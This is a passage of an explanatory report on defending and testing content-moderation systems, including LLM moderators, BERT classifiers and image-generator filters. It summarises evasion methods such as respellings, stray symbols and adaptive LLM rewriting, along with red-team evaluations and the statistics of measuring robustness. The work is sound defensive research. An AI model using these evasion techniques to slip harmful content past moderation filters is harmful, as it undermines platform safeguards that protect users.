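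The researchers suggest that the unseen attack shared patterns with the five known ones. This may be why the model handled a new attack better than the image classifiers of Stimberg and colleagues, which improved much less on kinds of alteration they had not been trained on.

The altered examples also need correct labels. Bespalov and colleagues compared several word-replacement methods, one of which turned a slur into "wolf". A model trained to label the result toxic would learn to flag harmless text.

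#### Suppressing one attention head

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of a classifier that attacks exploit. Language models such as BERT process text in layers, each of which contains several attention heads. A head updates each token with information from the others:

output for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1, and vⱼ is the information that the head takes from token j. In "you are a clown", a head might give most of the weight to "clown" and so pass evidence of an insult to later layers. The tested versions of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa each have 144 heads.

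The researchers trained both models on Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, many of which are hateful but contain no abusive words. They then used a white-box attack to replace words in the test texts and kept the altered texts that fooled each model, so accuracy on these texts started near zero. They measured how accuracy changed when they set a head's output to zero. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, doing this to a single head raised accuracy by 70.4 percentage points.

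They also compared suppressing two heads with two kinds of retraining: adversarial training that shifts the model's internal representation of the text, and data augmentation, which adds altered texts to the training data. The table shows accuracy on the attacked texts, with accuracy on unaltered texts in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Two heads suppressed | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
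|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

Suppression worked best on Jigsaw, and augmentation worked best on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how many heads the models relied on. On Jigsaw, where particular words give away most toxic comments, each model relied heavily on one head, which the attack exploited. On ToxiGen, the evidence was spread over many heads, so removing one or two helped less, while retraining could adjust them all.

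#### What the 70.4 points measure

The attack made permitted comments look toxic as well as the reverse. RoBERTa's Jigsaw test set had only 583 toxic comments, but the model misclassified 2,415 altered comments, so at least 1,832 of those (76%) were permitted comments that it now flagged. Suppressing the head makes the model flag fewer comments, which corrects such errors and could alone account for all 70.4 points.

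The small drop in accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw text is also misleading, because only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic and missing many of them barely changes the accuracy. On a set that was half toxic, suppressing the same head lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. If the extra errors were all missed toxic comments, recall fell by about 23 percentage points. A platform that adopted this defence might catch fewer rule-breaking posts than before.

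The difference in class balance may also explain part of the reversal. About half of the ToxiGen test set was toxic, so a defence that works by flagging less text would help less there.

The researchers extended the method to Llama Guard 2, where suppressing one of 1,024 heads recovered 37.3 points on ToxiGen. They did not measure how this affected performance on unaltered text. They tested the modified models on texts altered to fool the original ones. An attacker who knew about the change could calculate new alterations to fool the modified models.

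#### Unequal results across groups

Suppression helped more with texts about some groups than others. With two heads suppressed, BERT recovered 49.7 points on attacked Jigsaw comments that mentioned Black people, 57.5 on those that mentioned white people and 90 on those that mentioned Hindus. The figure for Hindus is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, recovery ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for statements about Native Americans.

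Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the differences to attacks that exploit different heads for different groups. Accuracy on the attacked texts was near zero before the defence, so the figures mainly measure how unevenly the defence works, more than the unequal vulnerability they describe. A platform that reported only the average would still miss that some groups had gained much less protection.

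#### Fine-tuning on real platform posts

Platforms could train their models on the many real posts that moderators have already labelled. Jian and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning three small language models, each on 5,000 posts from a working moderation system. Half the posts were harmful and half harmless, and they covered the same five categories as EvoHarmBench. They then ran the full twelve-round attack again. The table gives the attack success rate over all the benchmark's posts.

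| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved. The attack's success rate against it fell from 98.6% to 79.0% on pornographic posts but rose from 83.5% to 86.9% on traffic diversion.

These results are much worse than those of Bespalov and colleagues, probably because the tests were so different. Bespalov and colleagues trained on the output of attack programs and tested against a similar program that could change only a limited number of words. Jian and colleagues trained on a fixed set of posts, and their attacker was a language model that could rewrite the whole text and learn from each failure. The training format may also have hurt, because the fine-tuned models learned to answer only "yes" or "no", while the benchmark's prompts also asked for a reason.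 The experiment doesn't rule out gains from training on the successful rewrites.

### Combining detectors

Two detectors should catch more than one, provided they miss different posts. If a post passes only when both detectors miss it, then

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose a platform uses two detectors, A and B, and flags a post if either one does. Each misses 20% of rule-breaking posts. If their errors are unrelated, the pair misses only 4%. But if B misses 70% of the posts that A misses, the pair misses 14%, and adding B raises recall by six percentage points. B also adds false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%.

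Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, so pairing the two best moderators may help less than you would expect from their separate scores.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't identify which one. A moderation system could act whenever any of its models flags a post, but it would then have the false positives of every model.

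EvoHarmBench gives a rough idea of how well combining two models would work for moderation. Of 1,000 rewritten posts developed against GPT-5.5, 76.6% succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 50.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Requiring posts to pass both models would therefore let through between 27% and 50% of them, depending on how far the successes overlap. This is a clear improvement on GPT-5.5 alone, but the posts were not developed against the two models together.

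Detectors that use different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. A respelled word that evades a token-based classifier may not evade one that analyses images, though a coded insult could easily evade both.

### Signals from accounts and behaviour

Rewording a post doesn't change who posted it. A platform can also consider the account's age, its past violations, how fast it posts, and whether other accounts are posting similar text or the same link.

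An invented example shows how much this evidence could add. Suppose "you are a clowwn" scores 0.14, as in the earlier example, and that this is a true probability. The odds that it breaks a rule are 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.16. The account has just sent similar messages to 50 strangers, a pattern 20 times as common among rule-breaking posts as among permitted ones. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,

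new odds = 0.16 × 20 = 3.3, which is a probability of about 0.77

A platform that sends posts to reviewers at 0.60 would now catch this one.

These signals work best against spammers and organised campaigns, which rely on volume. They are little help against someone who sends a single threat from an old account with a clean record, or against a hijacked account that still has a good reputation. They can also count against innocent people, such as new users, who have no history, and volunteers sharing an emergency number, who may look like spammers. EvoHarmBench and the layout tests gave the moderators only text, so their results can't show how much account signals would help.

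### Rapid updating

When users or reviewers find an evasion that works, the platform can add the image involved to a hash database, describe the trick in an LLM moderator's policy, or retrain a classifier. The benefit depends on how quickly the platform finds and fixes the problem. Suppose spammers send 500 posts an hour using a new disguise, and the platform takes six hours to notice and two to confirm it. By then, 4,000 posts are up. Rewriting the policy in one more hour would let another 500 through, while taking two days to retrain and test a classifier would let through another 24,000.

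The policy change is faster, but Yang and colleagues warn that prompt-based fixes depend heavily on their wording and don't generalise well. A new hash catches only close copies of one picture. Updating therefore works best against patterns that attackers reuse, and it can't help the people who saw the first posts.

Hasty updates also cause wrongful removals. If a platform responds to the coded threat about "the gardener" by blocking the phrase, it will remove posts about gardening. Human confirmation reduces such mistakes and stops people from using false reports to get harmless posts blocked, but it adds to the delay.

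### Wrongful flags

Classifiers already wrongly flag some groups' speech more than others', and stronger defences can make this worse. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective. On a dataset of short posts, many with explicit language, the services wrongly flagged between 41% and 77% of the non-hateful posts. These were hard cases, so the rates on ordinary posts would be far lower.

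The services relied heavily on words that name a group. On one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. When the researchers swapped words in otherwise identical sentences, those with "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than those with the corresponding majority-group word. Training data probably explains much of this. In the dataset of short posts, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral names for minority groups were labelled as hate, so a model trained on similar data could learn to treat the name itself as evidence of hate.

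Two of the researchers classified a sample of 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged. Some were counter-speech, which challenges hate and often repeats its language. Others contained dialect, such as African-American English, or reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. The table shows some of the categories as a share of each service's false positives.

| Type of permitted text | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
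|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

These figures are not false-positive rates, so the 10% for OpenAI does not mean that its service flags a tenth of reclaimed slurs, and the 0% for Perspective does not mean that it flags none. The labels are debatable, since the researchers judged that between 2% and 13% of the texts labelled harmless were hateful. Some of the services have changed their models since 2024, so current figures may differ.

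Several of the defences above could add to these errors. Someone who respells a reclaimed slur to avoid a wrongful removal loses that protection once the platform normalises the spelling. Adversarial training on respelled insults could make a classifier more likely to flag any unusual spelling, including dialect. A platform can check for this by testing each defence on permitted posts that contain reclaimed slurs or dialect. EvoHarmBench contains no permitted posts, so even the small gain for Qwen3-4B could have come from flagging more posts overall.

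### Computing cost and delay

Character normalisation costs almost nothing, but adding a second detector can double the cost of moderation. Hartmann and colleagues list a price of $0.40 per 1,000 checks for Microsoft's service. At that price, a platform with 100 million posts a day would pay $40,000 a day to check each post once. The services also limited customers to between 1 and 25 queries per second by default, and the highest limit allows only about 2.2 million queries a day.

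Adversarial training takes more work at the start but adds none to each later check. ToxicTrap needed about 48 queries per tweet, so attacking all 16,652 offensive or hateful tweets in its training set once would take about 800,000 queries. A platform would have to repeat some of this work whenever it trained against new attacks.

A second detector also adds delay unless it runs at the same time as the first. To save time and money, a platform can run a cheap classifier on every post and send only suspicious ones to a slower, better model. If the cheap classifier flags 5% of posts, the platform pays to run the better model on only those. But evasive posts are altered to score low, so they may never reach the better model. The platform can also send the better model a random sample of low-scoring posts, which would reveal some of these misses but leave most of them up.

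## How is robustness measured before launch?

Even with defences like these, a platform needs to know how well the whole system works before using it to remove posts. An ordinary test runs the system on unaltered, labelled posts and measures recall, precision and the false-positive rate. A robustness test also has someone try to get posts past the system.

### A test programme in order

Before a platform launches a harassment classifier, its testers first describe the attacker they expect, including what the attacker needs to preserve in a post, what they can see, which tools they have and how many tries they get. A plausible attacker has one account, sees only whether a post stays up, can use a free language model, and gives up after ten tries. These assumptions can affect measured robustness as much as the classifier does, as the EvoHarmBench results with different rewriting models showed.

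Next, the testers collect ordinary harassment, permitted posts, and harassment that people have already disguised. They can find disguised harassment among posts that the current system missed but users reported. The permitted posts should include difficult ones, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The testers need to keep all these posts, and close copies of them, out of the classifier's training data, because a classifier can memorise posts it has trained on.

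Testers can disguise further posts themselves, preferably in the ways that real users do. For *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), three people read 2,000 messages from Twitter, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and other sources. They judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, and 121 of those (8%) seemed to contain alterations meant to get past moderation. The researchers based their test on the eleven kinds of alteration they identified. The messages came mostly from collections of abuse and spam, so the 8% is not an estimate of how common evasion is.

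People then have to confirm that the altered posts are still harmful, without seeing the originals, which would give away the disguise. Wang and colleagues showed two people 1,100 altered sentences in shuffled order, one at a time. On a scale of 1 to 5, the sentences averaged 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for how likely real users were to write them. But a high average can include many failures. If 12% of the sentences had scored 1 and the rest 5, the average toxicity would still have been about 4.5. Testers learn more from the share of altered posts that people no longer find harmful, because they can remove those posts from the count.

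The testers fix the decision threshold before the attack, using a separate set of posts, because they may otherwise be tempted to adjust it afterwards. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts at a threshold of 0.60 and misses half of the altered harassing posts. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 might catch most of those missed posts but wrongly flag 6% of permitted ones. The testers would then have to repeat every measurement on posts they had not used to choose the new threshold.

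Some published scores aren't tied to a particular threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates the company's free moderation model by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all possible thresholds. The model scores 0.950 for sexual text and 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. A developer can tell from these scores that threatening harassment is harder for the model, but not what share of threats it would catch at a chosen threshold. The scores date from September 2024 and cover only text, although the model also accepts images. The document includes no test of evasion.

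The testers then attack the system, within the number of tries they set at the start, and count the posts that pass. They repeat the test whenever someone retrains the classifier, rewords an LLM moderator's policy or changes how the software cleans up text. If the platform uses an outside service, the provider may change the model too. OpenAI's *omni-moderation-latest* page offers fixed versions, called snapshots, so developers can keep using the version they tested.

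A repeat test should include new attacks on the current version, not just the old altered posts. Those posts show whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but the attacker designed them to fool the previous version.

### What to count

Suppose the classifier catches 800 of 1,000 harassing posts, so its recall before alteration is 80%. The testers alter those 800 posts and 80 of them get past the classifier, for an attack success rate of 10%. If the 200 posts it originally missed still get past it after alteration, the classifier catches 720 of the 1,000, and its robust recall is 72%. The attack success rate covers only the 800 posts caught before alteration, so a rate of 10% does not mean that the classifier catches 90% of all altered harassment.

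The general formula is

robust recall = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × C

where R is recall before alteration, A is the attack success rate on the posts that the classifier caught, and C is the share of missed posts that it catches after alteration. C can be above zero if, for example, the classifier has learned to distrust odd spellings. If C were 10%, robust recall would be 74%. An attacker who tries the plain version first would have no reason to alter a post that already passes, so C matters only against attackers who alter everything in advance.

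Results from *MTTM* show that an attack success rate can be misleading on its own. Wang and colleagues ran abusive and pornographic texts through Google's Perspective, kept the ones it flagged, and altered them. The table gives the results for one alteration, inserting stray symbols into important words. The last column applies the formula above, assuming that C is zero and that the altered texts were typical of the flagged ones.

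| Texts | Flagged before alteration | Attack success rate on flagged texts | Estimated robust recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 80% (1,306 of 1,633) | 57.1% | 34% |
| Pornography | 31% (168 of 537) | 9.2% | 28% |

Perspective was six times as robust on pornography as on abuse when measured by attack success rate. But it had missed more than two-thirds of the pornographic texts before anyone altered them, so its estimated detection rate after the attack was lower for pornography than for abuse.

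Robust recall can also be misleading, because a classifier that flags every post has a robust recall of 100%. Testers therefore need to report the false-positive rate beside it. Suppose a new defence raises robust recall from 72% to 85% but raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. Among 100,000 posts, of which 2% are harassment, the defence catches at most 260 more harassing posts and wrongly flags 1,960 more permitted ones. The platform may still want the defence, especially if flagged posts only go to reviewers, but it should know about the extra false positives before deciding. Testers should also apply the same alterations to permitted posts.

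Overall figures can also hide large differences between groups. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classifier for child sexual abuse images that OpenAI released in November 2026. Its main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better. The OpenAI figures are for ordinary recall, but testers could also break down robust recall by group.

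### What each kind of test can reveal

Testers can choose from several kinds of test, which have different blind spots.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of labelled posts | Whether a new version beats the old one on the same posts | Methods of evasion that nobody put in the set |
| Functional tests | Which kinds of content the classifier misjudges | How common each kind is |
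| Metamorphic tests | Harmless alterations that change the verdict | Posts that the classifier misjudges both before and after |
| Expert red team | New ways to evade the system | How often they would work |
| Automated adaptive attack | How far one attacker gets with a given number of tries | Attackers with better methods |
| Silent running on live traffic | False positives, delay and cost on real posts | How attackers respond once the system acts |

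#### Fixed sets

A fixed test set can easily be reused to compare models. For example, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores for six models on a moderation dataset from 2022, and all six fall between 79% and 83%. But a public set gets less useful over time. Its posts can end up in training data, and developers may keep changes that happen to improve their scores on it. Users also change how they evade moderation, and a fixed set doesn't reflect those changes.

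#### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability at a time, such as whether a classifier recognises a threat phrased as an opinion. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has 29 such tests, each made up of short sentences. The researchers chose the abilities to test from a list of 59, which they drew up after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests use hateful sentences. The other eleven use permitted sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five annotators labelled each sentence, and 3,728 remained after the researchers removed the ambiguous ones.

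Perspective was tested in December 2020 and SiftNinja, another commercial service, in January 2021. The table shows the share of sentences each service judged correctly.

| Test sentences | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Hateful, with spaces added between letters | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Hateful, with digits in place of some letters | 68.2% | 16.2% |
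| All permitted sentences | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Permitted, negating a hateful statement | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Permitted, quoting hate to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective flagged almost every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die", so it still had the weakness with negation that Hosseini and colleagues had found in 2017. SiftNinja correctly left 96% of these sentences unflagged, but only because it flagged very little overall. If the test had not also included hateful sentences, SiftNinja would have looked like the better service.

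The overall scores, 76.6% for Perspective and 33.2% for SiftNinja, depend on how many sentences the researchers wrote for each test and don't predict accuracy on a real platform. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result on a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Perspective could pass a test on swapped letters and still fail on a respelling that the tests don't include.

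Adapting the tests to another language takes more than translation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. It also needed different spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

#### Metamorphic tests

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct answer but do know how two of its answers should be related. For example, a route planner should find the same distance from A to B as from B to A if every road runs both ways. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the true distance.

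For a moderation classifier f and an alteration T that preserves a post's meaning, the relation is

f(T(x)) = f(x)

This lets testers use unlabelled posts. They can also check whether an alteration makes the classifier flag a permitted post, although *MTTM* tests only toxic texts. The method misses any post that the classifier gets wrong both before and after the alteration, so a classifier that never flags anything would pass every test.

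Wang and colleagues applied their eleven alterations to texts in English and Chinese. Against Perspective's abuse detection, ten of the alterations succeeded on between 19% and 84% of the flagged texts. The eleventh never worked on any system. The highest rates were 52% against a service from the Chinese company Baidu and 83% against one from Huawei. Stray symbols worked well against Perspective's abuse detection but at most 2% of the time on the two Chinese services. The researchers suspect that both services remove unusual symbols before scoring. This difference, which a single average would have hidden, suggests that removing such symbols would be a simple fix for Perspective.

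These tests work only if the alterations preserve the meaning. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the cases from leading text-testing tools were false alarms, because the altered sentence had a different meaning or broken grammar.

A test is also less informative once a developer trains on it. Wang and colleagues took 300 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and added them to its training data. Alterations had succeeded 12% to 81% of the time before this and at most 6% of the time afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed. But both versions were tested on the same kinds of alteration that had produced the added texts, so the results don't show whether the classifier became more robust in general. Testing that would have required holding some kinds back, as Stimberg and colleagues did with images. Wang and colleagues also labelled all 300 added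 texts as toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat alteration itself as a sign of abuse. They reported no results for permitted texts that had been altered, which could have shown whether it had.

#### Red teams and automated attacks

A red team is a group of people a developer asks to attack its system. They can try ideas no test designer has thought of, but they pursue whatever seems promising, so their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Developers can also turn a red team's attacks into a reusable test. Before releasing GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) had outside experts try to get around its safeguards, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated evaluation. The evaluation measured how often the system produced forbidden output and how often it refused requests it should have accepted.

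These attacks can no longer change in response to the system's defences once the developer has saved them. An automated adaptive attack, like the one in EvoHarmBench, can do this for thousands of posts. But a low success rate may only mean that the attack program is weak. A red team can help strengthen the program by suggesting methods to add.

#### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a new classifier scores real posts as they arrive, but the platform records the results without acting on them. Testers can see how many posts it would send to reviewers, whether it is fast enough, and which posts it would wrongly remove. They can label a sample of the flagged posts to estimate precision.

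Recall is harder to estimate because the missed posts are scattered among all the others. If 0.2% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 20 that do, and testers would need to label 150,000 posts to find about 300. They can save effort by focusing on posts where the old and new systems disagree. This shows which system is better but leaves out the posts both miss.

OpenAI did something similar with its classifier for child sexual abuse images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company evaluated the classifier on user-uploaded images and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If so, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52), which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely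 to contain abuse. It is unclear whether the classifier ran silently on live uploads or on a stored sample.

Results from companies that tried the classifier early are hard to compare because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall on one type of image.

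A silent trial on live traffic can't show how attackers will adapt, because the classifier takes no action they could react to. Evasive posts in that traffic are disguised to fool the old system, so the new classifier may catch them easily during the trial. It may miss many more a month after launch, once attackers have learned what it removes.

### How many items are enough?

Suppose testers make 300 independent tries and none gets through. The true pass rate could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper limit, they look for the pass rate p at which a run of 300 failures would have only a 5% chance:

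(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The result is compatible with a pass rate of almost 1%. If attackers make 10,000 similar tries a day, up to about 100 could succeed. When every try in a test fails, the upper limit on the pass rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so 3,000 failures in a row would lower it to 0.1%.

If some tries succeed, a common approximation for the 95% margin of error is

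1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In the example above, 80 of 800 altered posts (10%) passed, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the true attack success rate is probably between 8% and 12%. Testers can also use the formula to decide how many items to collect. Alecci and colleagues calculated that they needed about 665 images for a margin of five points with 99% confidence, and used 1,000. That was more than enough to show that Amazon's service was the weakest on colour-inverted pictures, but not enough to say with confidence whether Google's was better than OpenAI's.

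Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Ten spellings of one insult tell testers less than ten different insults, because a classifier that misses one spelling is likely to miss others. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number of items = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of items, m is the average size of a group of similar items, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. At ρ = 0 every item counts in full, and at ρ = 1 each group counts as one item.

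The 5,002 posts that Jian and colleagues collected for EvoHarmBench form 229 clusters, or about 21.8 posts per cluster. If ρ is 0.3, which is only an assumption, they are worth

5,002 ÷ (1 + 20.8 × 0.3) ≈ 690 independent posts

The margin of error on GPT-5.5's 73.1% attack success rate then grows from 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The calculation assumes the clusters are equal in size, and unequal clusters would usually reduce the effective sample size further.

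HateCheck also repeats itself, since 2,947 of its 3,728 sentences come from 421 templates, each filled in with seven different groups' names. The repetition is useful for comparing groups. But if a classifier classified all seven versions of each template the same way, the 2,947 sentences would provide no more information about its overall accuracy than 421 would.

Testing more posts reduces only random error. If the attacker in the test is much weaker than real ones, the test will overestimate the system's robustness, even with ten times as many posts.

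### A published evaluation: ChatGPT Images 2.0

AI laboratories publish some results of this kind in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) evaluates the filters around an image generator. One layer checks the user's written request, and another, an AI model that reasons about the content policies, checks uploaded and generated images. Like filters on a social network, these are meant to catch forbidden material from users who want to get it through.

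OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, such as violent or sexual ones, and ran them through the generator. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image counted as violating the rules. OpenAI then checked which of the violating images the filters would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image.

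| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught only by the request layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| "Safe output", as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

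The filters missed three times as large a share of violating images in thinking mode, although the last row shows similar "safe output" rates for the two modes. OpenAI explains that the thinking model tends to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so the filters have fewer violating images to catch. The "safe output" rate may be the more relevant figure for users of the product, but it is misleading for judging the filters because it counts 2,427 standard-mode images that didn't need catching. If a platform put the same filters around a generator that produced more violating images, the rate would fall even if the filters' recall stayed the same.

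The card gives no confidence limits, but the counts are enough to estimate them roughly. If the images were independent, recall would be between about 94% and 97% in standard mode and between 84% and 90% in thinking mode. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. The thinking-mode range should be somewhat wider, though, because OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once to collect enough violating images, and images from the same prompt are likely to be similar.

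OpenAI doesn't report the filters' false-positive rate, either on the 2,427 harmless standard-mode images or on ordinary requests. This is a step back from the 2025 evaluation, which measured wrongful refusals.

The card also doesn't report whether people checked the grader's judgments. Using ten judgments per image reduces random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If both the grader and the filters miss a harmful image, it counts as safe. Counting thirty such images correctly in standard mode would lower recall from 96.1% to 92.0%. The card doesn't describe an attacker who revised a prompt after the filters blocked it, so the results may overstate how well the filters stop users who keep trying. For images that could help someone make biological weapons, OpenAI tested the filter on 772 examples, but reports only that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text filters.

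OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a later release, breaks the results down by category and tests whether the differences between models are statistically significant. It compares two new models with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. A forbidden image reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with one new model, 1.41% with the other and 1.64% with Images 2.0, but none of these differences was significant. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader may make errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts. It again gives no false-positive rate.

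The 1.64% figure for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.9% implied by its card, where 27 of 3,112 images got through. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, which may come from different prompts, a different grader or changes to the filters. The new models did at least as well as Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but would have looked worse if their results had been compared with the older card.

The later card also omits the number of prompts, which matters most for the smallest categories. Both new models have a reported failure rate of 0.00% for extremism, but the published percentages in that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 independent tries, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 7.4%, so the true rate could be several times the overall average.

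## How do platforms decide that a system is good enough to launch?

To decide whether to launch a system, a platform needs a launch criterion, which is the test result the system must reach before it makes real decisions. For example, a platform might require a harassment classifier to catch 70% of harassing posts and wrongly flag no more than 1% of permitted ones. The platform separately chooses a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post. It applies the launch criterion once to each new version and the threshold to every post, and it can change the threshold at any time without launching a new version. Both choices depend on how bad the platform thinks it is to miss a prohibited post or to flag a permitted one.

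### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. Write C_wrong for the cost of acting against a permitted post and C_miss for the cost of leaving a rule-breaking one alone, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

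which rearranges to

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. This helps because nobody can measure the harm of a wrongly deleted post on its own. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the platform should remove a post when the probability that it breaks the rules is above 50%. If deleting a harmless joke is four times as bad as missing an insult, the threshold should be 80%. For threats of violence, the platform may consider a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, which lowers the threshold to 10%.

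The harm from a mistake also depends on what the platform does to the post. Sending a permitted post to a reviewer wastes a minute of someone's time, while deleting it silences the poster, so the threshold for review should be much lower than the one for deletion.

The rule only works if p is a true probability. Suppose a platform deletes posts at 0.95, but only 80% of the posts that score 0.95 break a rule. At that score, the platform is acting as though a wrongful removal were four times as bad as a miss, whatever it intended. Evasion instead makes scores too low. A reader can tell that "you are a clowwn" is an insult, but the invented classifier gave it 0.14.

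### Meta's 95% threshold for advertisers

Meta's public descriptions of its thresholds give no numbers, but internal documents seen by Reuters contain one. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the investigation, which Horwitz published in November 2025. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain that the advertiser is committing fraud. Putting that into the cost rule gives

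0.95 = C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss), so C_wrong = 19 × C_miss

A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one alone. Advertisers that score 94% would escape the ban, although there would be about 16 fraudsters among them for every honest business.

That reading is too simple, though, because Meta doesn't leave all the others alone. It charges likely scammers below the threshold more to win its ad auctions, which the documents call "penalty bids". Its real choice near 95% is between a ban and a penalty. Let b be the harm that a scammer still does while paying the higher price, and assume that the penalty costs an honest advertiser very little. Banning is then better when

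(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × b

and a 95% threshold implies that C_wrong is 19 times b. If the penalty prevents half of the harm, b is half of C_miss, and Meta is weighing a wrongful ban at 9.5 times a scammer it does nothing about. If the penalty prevents almost nothing, the ratio is back near 19. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that testing after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Stone gave no sizes for either effect, so b is unknown.

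Revenue complicates the calculation further. One document from February 2025 states that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. The manager in charge noted that this allowance covered lost income from scam ads as well as from harmless ads blocked by mistake. The cost rule above assumes that a correct ban costs nothing. If it costs the platform R in lost revenue, the rule becomes

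p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss − R)

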